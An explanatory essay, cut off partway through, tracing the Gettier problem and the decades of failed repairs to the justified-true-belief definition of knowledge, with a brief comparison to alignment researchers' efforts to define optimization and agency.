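# Defining knowledge after Gettier, and what it suggests about defining optimization and agency

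## What did Gettier show, and what is definition by counterexample?

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, ask what a person needs beyond an opinion in order to know something. In June 1963 Edmund Gettier, a philosopher at Wayne State University, published a three-page paper arguing against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. He described two imaginary situations in which a man's belief is true and well supported, but the man does not have knowledge. Nearly all epistemologists agreed with him. Many tried to repair the definition, others answered with new counterexamples, and the exchange went on for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026), no analysis of knowledge has been widely accepted.

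Philosophers have tried to define causation in much the same way. More recently, some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, have tried to define "optimization" and "agency" this way too. The history of attempts to define knowledge is therefore some evidence about how their attempts will go.

### The definition

The knowledge at issue is knowledge of facts. Susan may know that Alyssa is a musician; knowing Alyssa, or knowing how to ride a bicycle, is a different matter. The definition that Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, set out to refute runs as follows. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if

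1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

Philosophers abbreviate "justified true belief" to JTB. The truth condition is there because nobody can know something false, such as that eighty-four is a prime number. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if it does land tails. "Justified" here means only that the person's belief has adequate support. She need not have defended it to anyone, and most people who know that five plus five is ten would not know how to defend it.

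A condition is necessary for something if the thing never occurs without it, and sufficient if the thing always occurs with it. The psychologists Smith and Medin (1981) give the example of a square, which is a closed figure with four equal sides and equal angles. Each of these features is necessary, and together they are sufficient. Without the equal angles, the remaining features are still true of every square, but they are also true of a diamond with unequal angles, so they are no longer sufficient.

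An analysis here is a list of conditions, like the one for the square, that are each necessary, together sufficient, and stated without using the concept being analyzed. It has to hold in every possible case, including cases that never occur. If all the squares in the world happened to be red, being red would still not be part of what a square is. An invented story can therefore refute an analysis, as long as what it describes is possible.

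### Smith, Jones and the ten coins

Gettier argued that truth, belief and justification are not enough for knowledge, though he did not dispute that knowledge requires all three. In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job, and the argument goes like this.

1. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get the job, and ten minutes ago Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket.
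2. Smith deduces from this that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. He sees that the conclusion follows, and believes it for that reason.
3. The president was wrong. Smith himself will get the job.
4. Smith also has ten coins in his own pocket, and is unaware of it.
5. So the conclusion is true, Smith believes it, and he is justified in believing it. By JTB, he knows it.
6. But he does not know it. The coins in Smith's pocket make the conclusion true, and he arrived at it by counting the coins in Jones's.

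The other case has the same structure. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Gettier stated two assumptions before he gave the cases. The first, which philosophers call fallibilism, is that a person can be justified in believing something false, in the same sense of "justified" that knowledge requires. The second is that if a person is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P and accepts Q as a result, then that person is justified in believing Q. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Gettier and Justified True Belief* illustrates both with a simpler example. Letters, telephone calls and a recent visit have convinced you that Tom lives in San Francisco, and you infer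 that he lives in California. But Tom has moved to Los Angeles. Your belief that he lives in California is justified and true, but you inferred it from a false belief.

A defender of JTB could reject either assumption. If fallibilism is false, Smith was never justified, because his evidence left room for error, and the counterexample fails. But most of what people ordinarily claim to know would then not count as knowledge either, since testimony, memory and observation nearly always leave some room for error. Rejecting the assumption about deduction seems to replace one odd result with another, because Smith would be justified in believing the premise and reason faultlessly to the conclusion, yet not be justified in believing the conclusion. It also would not have protected JTB for long, because philosophers soon produced counterexamples that involve no deduction.

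The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* identifies two features that such examples share. The justification is good but fallible, and some odd circumstance makes the belief true anyway. The belief is true and justified, but only luck brings the truth and the justification together. Gettier did not propose a fourth condition to exclude this luck, or explain the problem beyond presenting the cases.

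### How old was the definition?

Gettier named two contemporary philosophers as his targets, A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm, for books published in 1956 and 1957. He mentioned Plato only in a footnote, writing that Plato "seems to be considering" some such definition in one dialogue and is "perhaps accepting one" in another. Textbooks often go further and present JTB as the definition that philosophers had accepted since Plato. The Rebus Community's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, for example, takes a phrase from Plato's *Meno*, about correct opinion tied down by an account of the reason why, and translates it term by term into justified true belief.

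The common story that philosophers before Gettier had long defined knowledge as justified true belief is wrong, or at least badly exaggerated. *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh 2025) examined nine English-language epistemology textbooks from 1899 to 1959 and found few attempts to define knowledge at all. Many philosophers of the period denied that knowledge was a kind of belief. John Cook Wilson, at Oxford, held that a man who knows a thing does not believe it. These philosophers thought Plato agreed with them, and in 1949 A. D. Woozley, who rejected the separation of knowledge from belief, still called it "the traditional view". Ayer had already proposed in a 1947 lecture that knowing is a matter of true belief with good evidence, and by 1952 Gilbert Ryle noted "quite a vogue" for such definitions.

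Dutant (2015), in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis*, shows how quickly the story that JTB was the traditional view formed. In 1960 Ryle, in an encyclopedia entry on epistemology, still described the traditional view as holding that knowledge is an infallible state of mind. In 1967 Anthony Quinton, in another encyclopedia's entry on knowledge, called JTB traditional and said that Gettier had refuted it. Dutant's hypothesis, offered in broad strokes, is that the tradition required knowledge to have a mark that only true beliefs can have and that an attentive person can always recognize, as Descartes thought of clear and distinct ideas. Gettier's cases don't refute that view, since Smith's belief has no such mark and so was never a candidate for knowledge, but hardly any belief has the mark. Dutant's hypothesis fits awkwardly with the Oxford philosophers who held that knowledge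 was not belief at all. Still, he and Verhaegh agree on the main point, that JTB became popular only around the middle of the twentieth century. Dutant attributes its rise to some philosophers no longer requiring knowledge to be infallible, while Verhaegh puts more weight on their giving up the idea that knowing is a mental act, different in kind from believing.

Cases like Gettier's appeared long before the definition became popular. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers who take a mirage for water and, on reaching the spot, find real water under a rock. Bertrand Russell described a man who reads the right time off a stopped clock. He presented this as a true belief that is not knowledge, but did not use it to argue against defining knowledge in terms of justification.

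Counting from Ayer's lecture, philosophers had explicitly discussed JTB for only about sixteen years when Gettier refuted it, so we can infer little from its refutation about definitions that have survived long scrutiny. We can learn much more from the trouble philosophers have had replacing it in the sixty years since.

### Testing a definition by cases

The method was also fairly new as a way of defining knowledge. Verhaegh traces much of it to Norman Malcolm, who argued in 1942 that a philosopher may appeal to how people would describe a situation even if it never arises. Malcolm later applied this to a walk in a gorge. You say there will be water in it, and there is. If you had no particular reason, people will say that you thought so and were right. If your reason was that it rained three days ago, they will be inclined to say that you knew. The two cases differ only in the reason, so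 Malcolm concluded that having a reason is necessary for knowing. Gettier had been a graduate student at Cornell, where Malcolm taught, and named Malcolm as the dominant influence on his development.

Philosophers now call this the method of cases. Edouard Machery, a critic of the method, explains in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* that a philosopher using it describes an actual or possible situation, judges what is true in that situation, and uses the judgement to assess an analysis of a concept or a claim about what must be true. He distinguishes the details of the story that bear on the question from those that don't. The coins and Fords in Gettier's cases don't bear on it, so anyone who has understood one case can make up others. Machery thinks people make these judgements the same way they make judgements about a newspaper story, without a special faculty of intuition, though this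 leaves open whether the judgements are reliable.

A counterexample cycle begins when someone proposes a set of conditions. A critic then looks for a case where people's judgement doesn't match the conditions. Smith meets the conditions but doesn't have knowledge, so the conditions are not sufficient. A critic can also look for a case of knowledge that fails a condition. In 1966 Colin Radford described a quiz contestant who gives the correct year of Queen Elizabeth's death but thinks he is guessing. Radford held that the man knows the date without believing it, and therefore that belief is not necessary for knowledge. The proposer can contest the verdict, as many did with Radford's example, or accept it and change the definition by adding, replacing or tightening a condition. The critic then looks for a counterexample to the new definition.

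Agreement over a thousand cases does not establish a definition, because a single counterexample that people accept still refutes it. A repaired definition can also exclude too much. Requiring infallible evidence handles Smith's case, but it rules out so much ordinary knowledge that most philosophers consider it a worse failure than the one it fixes.

Some alignment researchers have taken on the same kind of task because they want to tell whether an AI system is optimizing for something, or is an agent with its own goals, without waiting to see what it does. A proof about such systems, or a tool for detecting them, needs a definition to start from. Alex Flint has proposed that an optimizing system is one that tends toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting states, despite disturbances. John Wentworth wants what he calls a True Name, a mathematical formulation of a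 concept that still holds up when something optimizes hard against it. The Gettier literature is discouraging for such projects, because capable people spent decades proposing definitions of knowledge and finding counterexamples without agreeing on a result, and a safety guarantee can be no better than the definition it relies on. The method also already has critics on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment work appears. The post *Concepts Don't Work That Way* argues against the assumption that a concept is built out of necessary and sufficient conditions, and attributes a great deal of misguided philosophy to ignorance of cognitive science.

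### What would count as converging?

People who ask whether this kind of work converges may have different outcomes in mind. One is survival, where a single definition remains and nobody can produce an accepted counterexample to it. No definition of knowledge has achieved this. Survival is also weak evidence that a definition is correct unless people have searched hard for counterexamples. JTB survived from 1947 to 1963, although Dharmottara's mirage would have refuted it from the start.

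They may instead mean narrowing, where successive definitions disagree on fewer and fewer cases even if the dispute is never settled. But there is no end of possible cases, so it is hard to say how to count them. If cases are weighted by how often they occur, JTB was nearly right from the start. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that Gettier situations are rare in practice, but explains that this did not satisfy epistemologists because someone who cannot say what makes a situation a Gettier case cannot say what makes an ordinary situation ordinary either. This is a good reply for anyone who wants to understand knowledge, but it has less force for someone who only wants to sort beliefs and can tolerate a few errors.

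The last possibility is equivalence, where definitions that start from independent ideas can be proved to pick out exactly the same things. A square can be defined by its sides and angles, or as a four-sided figure whose diagonals are equal in length and cut each other in half at right angles. Neither definition mentions what the other relies on, but a short proof shows that they agree on every figure. Computability is the famous example on a larger scale. This agreement does not depend on anyone's verdict about a story, although both definitions could still miss the concept that people had in mind.

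The independence is essential. Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. If they are right, JTB is equivalent to defining knowledge as reliably produced true belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. But that equivalence follows from how they define "justified", so it supports neither definition of knowledge, and any counterexample to one is a counterexample to both.

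## What happened when philosophers tried to repair the definition?

Michael Clark published a repair in December 1963, six months after Gettier's paper and in the same journal. Other philosophers found counterexamples to it within two years, and later found counterexamples to the repairs that followed. Nearly all the repairs defined knowledge as true belief plus some further condition. They differed over whether that condition concerns the reasons behind the belief, its causes, the evidence the person lacks, or what she would have believed if things had been different.

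### No false grounds

In both of Gettier's cases Smith reasons from something false, either that Jones will get the job or that Jones owns a Ford. Clark added a fourth condition, that the belief be "fully grounded", meaning that the person's grounds for it are true, her grounds for those grounds are true, and so on. In Gettier's cases the false belief logically guarantees the true one, but Clark noticed that a counterexample doesn't need this feature. Suppose Brown, who is usually reliable, tells Smith that Jones owns a Ford. Brown has confused Jones with someone else, but Jones does own a Ford. Smith is right by luck, and Clark's condition rules out his belief as knowledge because it rests on Brown's mistake.

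In 1964 John Turk Saunders and Narayan Champawat replied that Clark's condition was too weak. In their example, Brown correctly tells Smith that Jones has always owned a Ford. The next day Jones sells it and buys a Volkswagen, and an hour later he wins another Ford in a raffle. Smith still believes that Jones owns a Ford, and everything he relies on seems to be true, but he doesn't know it. Goldman pointed out in *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967) that Clark could defend the condition. Smith presumably also assumes that Jones owns a Ford today because he owned one yesterday, and that assumption is false.

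Keith Lehrer's 1965 counterexample is harder to answer. Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford, because he believes that Jones and Brown both work there and both own Fords. He is right about Jones but wrong about Brown's car. One of his grounds is false, so on Clark's definition he does not know that someone in the office owns a Ford. But he plainly does, because what he knows about Jones is enough.

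Solving one of these counterexamples makes the other harder to solve. To deal with the raffle, Clark has to count unstated assumptions among a person's grounds. But people make many such assumptions, and the more of them count, the more likely it is that one is false and the person loses knowledge she obviously has. The natural compromise is to require only that the essential grounds be true. Even that does not help when there is no reasoning at all, as in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes there is a dog there. He is looking at a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, but a real dog is hidden a few feet away. James seems to have simply looked, without inferring anything from a falsehood. A defender could answer that he tacitly assumed the thing he saw was a dog, but this brings back the problem with counting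 unstated assumptions.

### A causal connection

Goldman instead argued that Smith lacks knowledge because the fact that makes his belief true has nothing to do with why he holds it. Smith believes that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, which is true only because Brown is in Barcelona. If Smith had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, he would have known. On Goldman's definition, S knows that P if and only if the fact that P is causally connected, in an "appropriate" way, with S's believing that P. He meant this to cover only empirical knowledge, and thought justified true belief was an adequate definition for other kinds, such as mathematical knowledge.

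In his main example, a mountain erupts and leaves lava around the countryside. Centuries later, someone sees the lava, infers that there was an eruption, and so knows there was one. In a second version, a man removes all the lava after the eruption. A century later, another man, who has never heard of the volcano, scatters lava to make it look as if the mountain had erupted. The observer has the same evidence and draws the same true conclusion, but she doesn't know there was an eruption, because it played no part in causing her belief.

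Goldman could not require a fact to cause the belief in every case, because people know some things about the future, and the future cannot cause present beliefs. He therefore allowed the fact and the belief to share a cause. If a friend tells you on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday, his intention causes both your belief and his trip. If he changes his mind and a kidnapper then forces him downtown at gunpoint, your belief is true, but you did not know, because his intention did not cause the trip. An unbroken causal chain is not enough either. Suppose a reporter writes about an event he saw, a misprint turns the story into a denial, and a careless reader misses the word "not". The event caused the reader's true belief, but he is wrong about how the news reached him. Goldman therefore required a person who relies on inference to have reconstructed the important links in the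 chain correctly, but he admitted that it is hard to say in general which links are important. He also left the list of "appropriate" causal processes open.

The causal theory handles the cases that were problems for Clark's theory. In Lehrer's office case, one good causal route through Jones is enough for Smith to know, whatever he believes about Brown. In the raffle case, Smith does not know, because the Ford Jones used to own did not cause him to own the new one. Goldman's theory also counts some beliefs as knowledge that Clark's would exclude. Most people who know that Lincoln was born in 1809 have forgotten where they learned it and could give no evidence for it now, but memory still connects the belief to the fact.

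### No defeaters

Lehrer and Thomas Paxson took a different approach in 1969. Smith has evidence that Jones owns a Ford, but if he learned that Jones is driving a rented car, he would no longer be justified in believing that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. A truth that would undo a person's justification is called a defeater. More exactly, if evidence J justifies S in believing P, then a true proposition Q defeats that justification when J and Q together do not justify S in believing P.

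Lehrer and Paxson applied the idea only to beliefs that rest on other statements. They defined such knowledge as "undefeated justified true belief", as quoted in Hauptli's lecture supplement on their paper. They also used the case of Tom Grabit to show that the condition in its simple form excludes too much.

1. You see a man hide a library book under his coat and walk out. You know him well, and it is Tom Grabit.
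2. Unknown to you, Tom's mother has said that Tom was thousands of miles away that day, and that his identical twin John was in the library.
3. It is true that she said this, and if you learned only that she had, you would no longer be justified in believing that Tom took the book. So your justification is defeated.
4. But the mother is a pathological liar and John does not exist. You saw Tom take the book, and you know that he did.

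Mrs Grabit's lie is a misleading defeater, because learning of it would shake your confidence only by pointing you away from the truth. Lehrer and Paxson responded by counting a truth as a defeater only if the person is justified in believing it to be false. Smith is justified in believing that Jones's car isn't rented, so the fact that it is rented defeats his justification, but you have no particular reason to think that Mrs Grabit kept quiet, so her lie doesn't defeat yours. They needed a further clause to prevent a critic from reintroducing the lie as half of a longer statement.

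Misleading defeaters are far more common than this story suggests. Gilbert Harman argued that for almost anything a person knows, there is some truth that would defeat her justification. For example, suppose your evidence makes P 99.9 per cent likely, and ticket 5,102 has won a lottery with a million tickets. Then it is true that either P is false or ticket 5,102 won. If you don't know who won and someone tells you only this, you should conclude that P is almost certainly false, because you had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong about P and the ticket had only a one-in-a-million chance of winning. A critic can construct a truth like this for any belief held on fallible evidence. Lehrer and Paxson's restriction blocks it only if you were not justified in believing that ticket 5,102 had lost. It is hard to deny that you were justified, but this too is disputed.

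Harman also described a case that points the other way. A woman reads a true newspaper report, by a trustworthy eyewitness, that a political leader has been assassinated. To prevent a panic, the leader's associates have filled the rest of the media with false denials, which nearly everyone else has seen but she has missed by chance. Harman judged that she does not know the leader is dead. Philosophers are less sure of this verdict than of Gettier's, but if it is right, it is hard to see how the restricted condition can support it without also implying that you don't know about Tom Grabit. In both cases, somebody has told a lie that the believer has not heard. The cases seem to differ in how many people heard the lie, or how easily the believer might have heard it, and the definition includes neither factor.

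### Reliability and the fake barns

Another proposal drops justification and defines knowledge as true belief produced by a reliable process, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. This excludes lucky guesses and does not require people to have reasons they can state. Fred Dretske thought it also made better sense of what animals know.

The best-known case against this simple version also led Goldman to give up his causal theory. Carl Ginet thought of it, and Goldman published it in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976). Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, naming what they see, and he points out a barn. His eyesight is excellent, the barn is in full view and he has time to look. Most people would agree that he knows it is a barn. But the district he has just entered is full of papier-mâché facades that travellers on the road always mistake for barns. Henry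 has not come across any of them yet, and the barn he is looking at is real. Goldman wrote that once we were told about the facades, we would be strongly inclined to take back the claim that Henry knows.

Henry's belief meets several of the proposed conditions at once. He doesn't infer it from anything false. The barn itself causes it through ordinary sight, so he has knowledge under the causal theory. Sight is generally reliable, so he also has knowledge under simple reliabilism. The plain no-defeaters condition excludes him, since learning about the facades would undo his justification, but it also excludes nearly everything else. The verdict that Henry lacks knowledge is open to dispute. Ernest Sosa, one of the main contributors to this literature, accepts that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, and surveys have since found many people who agree.

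Goldman concluded that a person knows that P only if he can distinguish the actual situation from every relevant situation in which P is false. If Judy has an identical twin, Trudy, and Sam often mixes them up, he doesn't know that he is seeing Judy, even when he gets it right. He does know if he regularly tells them apart, even if he has no idea how he does it. It was always possible that Henry was looking at a fake, but the facades make that possibility relevant.

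Whether someone knows something then depends on which alternatives are relevant. If all of them are, nobody knows anything about the world, because nobody can rule out that a demon is deceiving them. Goldman asked whether a facade would be relevant if the only ones were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there and was now gone, but he did not answer. He was attracted to the view that the word "know" contains no rule that settles the matter, and that what people treat as relevant depends partly on what they have just been thinking about. If so, the definition is incomplete, and completing it would make it more precise than the word it is supposed to define.

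### Sensitivity, closure and the red barn

The conditions philosophers proposed next are about what would have happened if things had been otherwise. Dretske proposed one in 1971, requiring reasons that the person would not have had unless P were true. Robert Nozick gave the idea its best-known form in 1981, and it now goes by the name of sensitivity. If P were false, S would not believe that P. Write B(P) for "S believes that P", ¬ for "not", and □→ for "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...". Then a belief is sensitive when

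¬P □→ ¬B(P)

Philosophers usually evaluate such statements using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, some more like the actual world than others. S's belief that P is sensitive if she does not believe P in the most similar worlds where P is false. Dharmottara's travellers fail this test because they would have seen the same mirage and believed the same thing if there had been no water under the rock. Smith fails it too, since even if Brown had been somewhere else, Smith would have believed that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona.

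To rule out the opposite error, Nozick also required that S would still believe P if circumstances were slightly different and P were still true. He also had to hold fixed the method by which S forms the belief. Suppose a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well, and so knows that he is. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was fine and she would believe them, so her belief fails the simple test. It passes when the method is held fixed, because if he were ill and she looked at him, she would notice.

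Sensitivity comes into conflict with a principle called closure. Roughly, if you know something and correctly deduce something else from it, you know that too. With K(P) for "S knows that P", a simple version is

if K(P) and K(P entails Q), then K(Q)

Gettier's second assumption was about justification, and the closure principle is its counterpart for knowledge. Without something like this principle, it is hard to explain how people learn by reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the conflict with the example of George, who can see and use his hands.

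1. George believes that he has hands. If he had none, perhaps because of an accident, he would notice. This belief is sensitive.
2. George also believes that he is not a handless victim of a demon who deceives him into thinking he has hands. If he were such a victim, he would still believe that he wasn't. This belief is not sensitive.
3. Having hands entails not being a handless victim of anything, and George can see that it does.
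4. So if sensitivity is necessary for knowledge, George may know that he has hands, but he cannot know something that obviously follows from it.

Dretske and Nozick accepted the result and rejected closure. In Dretske's example, a zoo visitor can know that the animals in a pen are zebras without knowing that they are not mules painted to look like zebras. This has some plausibility, because the visitor has not checked for paint. But rejecting closure also allows sentences such as "George knows that he has hands, but he doesn't know that he isn't the handless victim of a demon", which Keith DeRose called abominable. Most epistemologists have agreed that such sentences are reason enough not to reject closure.

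Saul Kripke showed that closure also fails in cases that have nothing to do with demons. Suppose, in the example of Henry and the barns, that the facades are always green and the real barns are always red, though Henry does not know that colour matters. He is looking at a real barn, but if it had not been there, a green facade would have stood in its place. His belief that he sees a red barn is sensitive, because he would not have believed that he saw anything red if he had been looking at a green facade. His belief that he sees a barn is not sensitive, because the green facade would have fooled him. If sensitivity determines which of these beliefs is knowledge, Henry knows that there is a red barn in front of him but does not know that there is a barn, even though the second claim follows from the first.

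Someone who finds it plausible that ordinary knowledge gives us no knowledge about demons has no similar reason to accept the result in Kripke's case. The case also shows that sensitivity does not explain the original judgement about Henry, since he seems to be lucky about the red barn in the same way as about the barn. The same problem arises if his barn stands where nobody could have put up a facade, because his belief is then sensitive even though the rest of the district is just as full of fakes.

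Sensitivity also excludes some ordinary knowledge. In Sosa's example, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building and knows that it will soon be in the basement. If the bag got stuck on the way, she would still believe that it was about to arrive, so her belief is not sensitive.

### Safety

In 1999 Sosa proposed reversing the conditional. Sensitivity is about what S would believe if P were false. Safety is about whether P would be true if S believed it:

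B(P) □→ P

In ordinary logic, "if not P, then not B" and "if B, then P" are equivalent. Sosa held that they are not equivalent when they concern what would have happened, as the demon case illustrates. George's belief that he is not a demon's victim fails the sensitivity test because he would still hold it in a world where a demon was deceiving him, however remote that world is. The safety test considers only worlds close to ours in which he holds the belief, and if there are no demons in or near our world, the belief is true in all of them. George can therefore know both that he has hands and that no demon has taken them. The belief about the rubbish bag is also safe, since the bag reaches the basement in nearly all similar situations.

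Sosa's formula has a technical fault. On the standard theories of such conditionals, "if A were the case, B would be" is automatically true when A and B are both actually true, so every true belief would count as safe. Philosophers therefore usually state the condition in terms of worlds directly:

for every nearby world w: if S believes P in w, then P is true in w

In words, S could not easily have believed P falsely. Henry's belief that he sees a barn fails this condition, because he could easily have been looking at a facade. If the facades are all green, though, his belief that he sees a red barn is safe while his belief that he sees a barn is not, so closure seems to fail here too. Defenders of safety usually reply by taking account of how he formed the belief. If Henry deduces that there is a barn from his belief that there is a red barn, he could not easily have gone wrong that way.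 This saves closure, but it means that Henry knows he is looking at a barn as long as he deduces it from his belief about a red barn, even though he doesn't understand why the colour matters.

Necessary truths show that safety is not enough for knowledge. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 7,919 is a prime number. It lands heads, so he believes it, and he is right. Since 7,919 is prime in every possible world, there is no world in which he believes this falsely, and his guess counts as safe. Sensitivity does not exclude the guess either, because it concerns what he would believe if 7,919 were not prime, and there is no such world. Duncan Pritchard, a longtime defender of an anti-luck condition, and others replied that the person's way of forming beliefs must not easily have led to any false belief, whether in P or in something else. Had the coin landed tails,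 the guesser would have believed falsely that 7,919 is not prime, so the new version excludes him. But the result now depends on how we describe his way of forming beliefs and which other beliefs we count, and the definition does not settle either.

Pritchard himself later gave a counterexample to the improved version. A man named Temp checks the temperature of a room on a broken thermometer whose reading fluctuates at random. Whenever the reading changes, a hidden helper adjusts the heating until the room matches it. Temp's beliefs are always true, and he could not easily have gone wrong. But he does not learn the temperature from the thermometer, because the room's temperature follows the reading rather than the reverse. Pritchard concluded that knowledge must also come from the person's own abilities, an idea already central to virtue epistemology.

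Juan Comesaña (2005) argued that safety is not necessary for knowledge either. The host of a Halloween party has asked Judy to give every guest the same, correct directions. He wants to keep Michael away, so if Judy sees Michael, the party will move to another house. One guest nearly comes convincingly disguised as Michael, but chooses another costume at the last minute. Judy gives him the directions. He seems to know where the party is, although he would have believed something false if he had dressed as Michael.

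A defender of safety can reply that the world with the costume is not near in the relevant sense, but this is ad hoc unless she can explain what makes a world near. Timothy Williamson, who accepts that knowledge requires safety, thinks we often cannot judge whether a belief is safe without first judging whether it is knowledge. This is no problem for him, since he does not want to analyze knowledge, but it makes safety useless as part of an analysis.

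### Did the definitions get better?

These are only the best-known repairs. *The Analysis of Knowing* (Shope, 1983), the standard survey of the first two decades, describes almost a hundred Gettier-like examples, most of which philosophers had devised to refute proposed solutions. According to a review in the *Review of Metaphysics* (1985), the book has a bibliography of 225 items and ends with Shope's own new definition. In 1994 Linda Zagzebski argued that a large class of repairs was bound to fail. According to both the 2017 and 2026 revisions of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, no analysis is widely accepted.

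| Condition | A case it handles | A case against it | The error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false grounds (1963) | Smith infers from "Jones owns a Ford" | One false ground among several good ones | Excludes knowledge |
| | | The robot dog | Admits luck |
| Causal connection (1967) | The replaced lava | Fake barns | Admits luck |
| No defeaters, plain form (1969) | Smith and the rented car | Tom Grabit's mother | Excludes knowledge |
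| No defeaters, restricted (1969) | Tom Grabit's mother | The assassination and the false denials | Admits luck |
| Reliable process (1970s) | A lucky guess | Fake barns | Admits luck |
| Telling apart relevant alternatives (1976) | Fake barns | A facade in Sweden | No clear verdict |
| Sensitivity (1971, 1981) | The mirage | The rubbish chute | Excludes knowledge |
| | | The red barn | Breaks closure |
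| Safety (1999) | The rubbish chute | Guessing that a number is prime | Admits luck |
| | | The Halloween party | Excludes knowledge |

Three of the repaired definitions probably get more actual beliefs wrong than JTB, the definition they were meant to replace. JTB fails only in rare cases like Gettier's. Clark's condition fails whenever someone has several good reasons for a belief and one bad one, which must happen to most people every day. The plain no-defeaters condition fails almost everywhere, and sensitivity fails for ordinary predictions, such as where the rubbish will end up. Goldman's causal theory does better, but it covers only empirical knowledge.

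Safety looks like an improvement over sensitivity. The revised version excludes lucky guesses in mathematics, and the other counterexamples need an unusual setup, either a hidden helper at the thermostat or a costume that somebody almost wore. Safety also gives the right answer about Smith, the mirage, the lava and the rubbish chute. There is some convergence here, if convergence means narrowing. But some of safety's success comes from its vagueness. When a case comes out wrong, a defender can often adjust what counts as nearby, and a less specific definition will also meet fewer counterexamples. The judgements about cases became less firm too. Almost everyone agrees about Smith, but competent philosophers disagree about Henry, the newspaper reader and the party guest. Conflict with a disputed judgement is weaker evidence against a definition, so some of the later counterexamples may not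 refute the definitions they were aimed at.

Some of the proposed definitions also moved closer to equivalence. Goldman observed that if Clark counted beliefs about causes among a person's grounds, their two definitions would be almost equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes safety and relevant alternatives as similar in both verdict and spirit, because the alternatives people treat as relevant tend to be close to the actual situation. One condition came from work on telling twins apart and the other from reversing Nozick's conditional, so their agreement carries some weight. But nobody can prove them equivalent until someone defines "relevant" and "nearby" independently.

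Philosophers did learn a good deal about parts of the problem. For example, they now distinguish luck in getting evidence from luck in being right given that evidence, which a simple ban on luck would treat alike. In 1968 Peter Unger proposed that a person knows something when it is not at all accidental that he is right about it, which fits Gettier's cases but leaves "accidental" unexplained. Someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and reads it is lucky to have the evidence, but given that evidence it is no accident that her beliefs are true, and she knows what she has read. Smith was lucky to be right given his evidence, and only that kind of luck seems to prevent knowledge.

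Closure played no part in Gettier's definition of knowledge, so a philosopher in 1963 could have ignored it. After Dretske, Nozick and Kripke, anyone who defines knowledge by what a person would believe in other circumstances has to check whether someone who knows a fact also knows what she deduces from it in simple steps. A good general record of reliability does not guarantee knowledge either. Henry's eyes work as well among the facades as anywhere else, but he lacks knowledge there. Whether a way of forming beliefs is reliable enough depends on where the person is using it and what else she might easily have met there.

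## Is there a general reason why new counterexamples kept appearing?

There is a general reason for one large class of definitions. *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (Zagzebski, 1994) describes a procedure for constructing a counterexample to any definition of the form "knowledge is true belief plus X", provided that X makes truth likely without guaranteeing it. X is whatever is supposed to distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess, such as justification or reliability.

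1. Suppose that knowledge is true belief plus X, and that X is closely connected with truth but does not guarantee it.
2. Then someone could have a false belief with as much X as knowledge requires.
3. The belief is false through bad luck, not because of some general feature of the situation that X could have excluded.
4. Change the story so that the belief is true after all, for a reason that has nothing to do with why it has X.
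5. This change leaves X as it was. The belief is now true and has X, so by the definition the person has knowledge.
6. But she is right only by luck, so she does not have knowledge.
7. Therefore true belief plus X is not sufficient for knowledge.

Premise 3 follows from the way philosophers repair definitions. Suppose that beliefs with X were false only when the light was dim. A philosopher could then make good light part of X, and every belief with the strengthened X would be true, contrary to premise 1. So if X still does not guarantee truth after every such addition, the remaining errors have no general description, and Zagzebski counts them as bad luck. A repair may deal with all the known errors, but a critic can build a new case from any error that is still possible.

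Gettier's own examples fit the procedure with a small adjustment. Borges (2016) points out in *Bad Luck for the Anti-Luck Epistemologist* that Smith's conclusion is never false in those stories. So to get the Ford example, you have to start from a version in which Brown is somewhere else, and then move him to Barcelona.

### Mary's husband and Dr Jones's patient

Zagzebski tried the procedure on Alvin Plantinga's theory, which was then new. Plantinga called X "warrant", and in 1993 he proposed that a belief has warrant when the person's faculties are working properly, in an environment they are suited to, according to a design that successfully aims at truth.

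Mary has good but imperfect eyesight. From fifteen feet away, in a dim living room, she sees a man in her husband's usual chair and believes that her husband is in the room. She has almost always been right about this before. The man is her husband's brother, but she has strong reason to think his brother is in Australia. Her eyes are working as well as usual and nobody is trying to fool her, so her belief has as much warrant as on any other evening, but it is false. If her husband were on the other side of the room, where she couldn't see him, her belief would be true and formed in the same way, but she still wouldn't know that he was there.

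Plantinga had suggested that in Gettier cases the situation always fails in some small way to match the design. Mary was arguably a little hasty, but no hastier than on the evenings when she was right. If that much care is too little for warrant, she lacks warrant on those evenings too, and so do most people for most of their beliefs.

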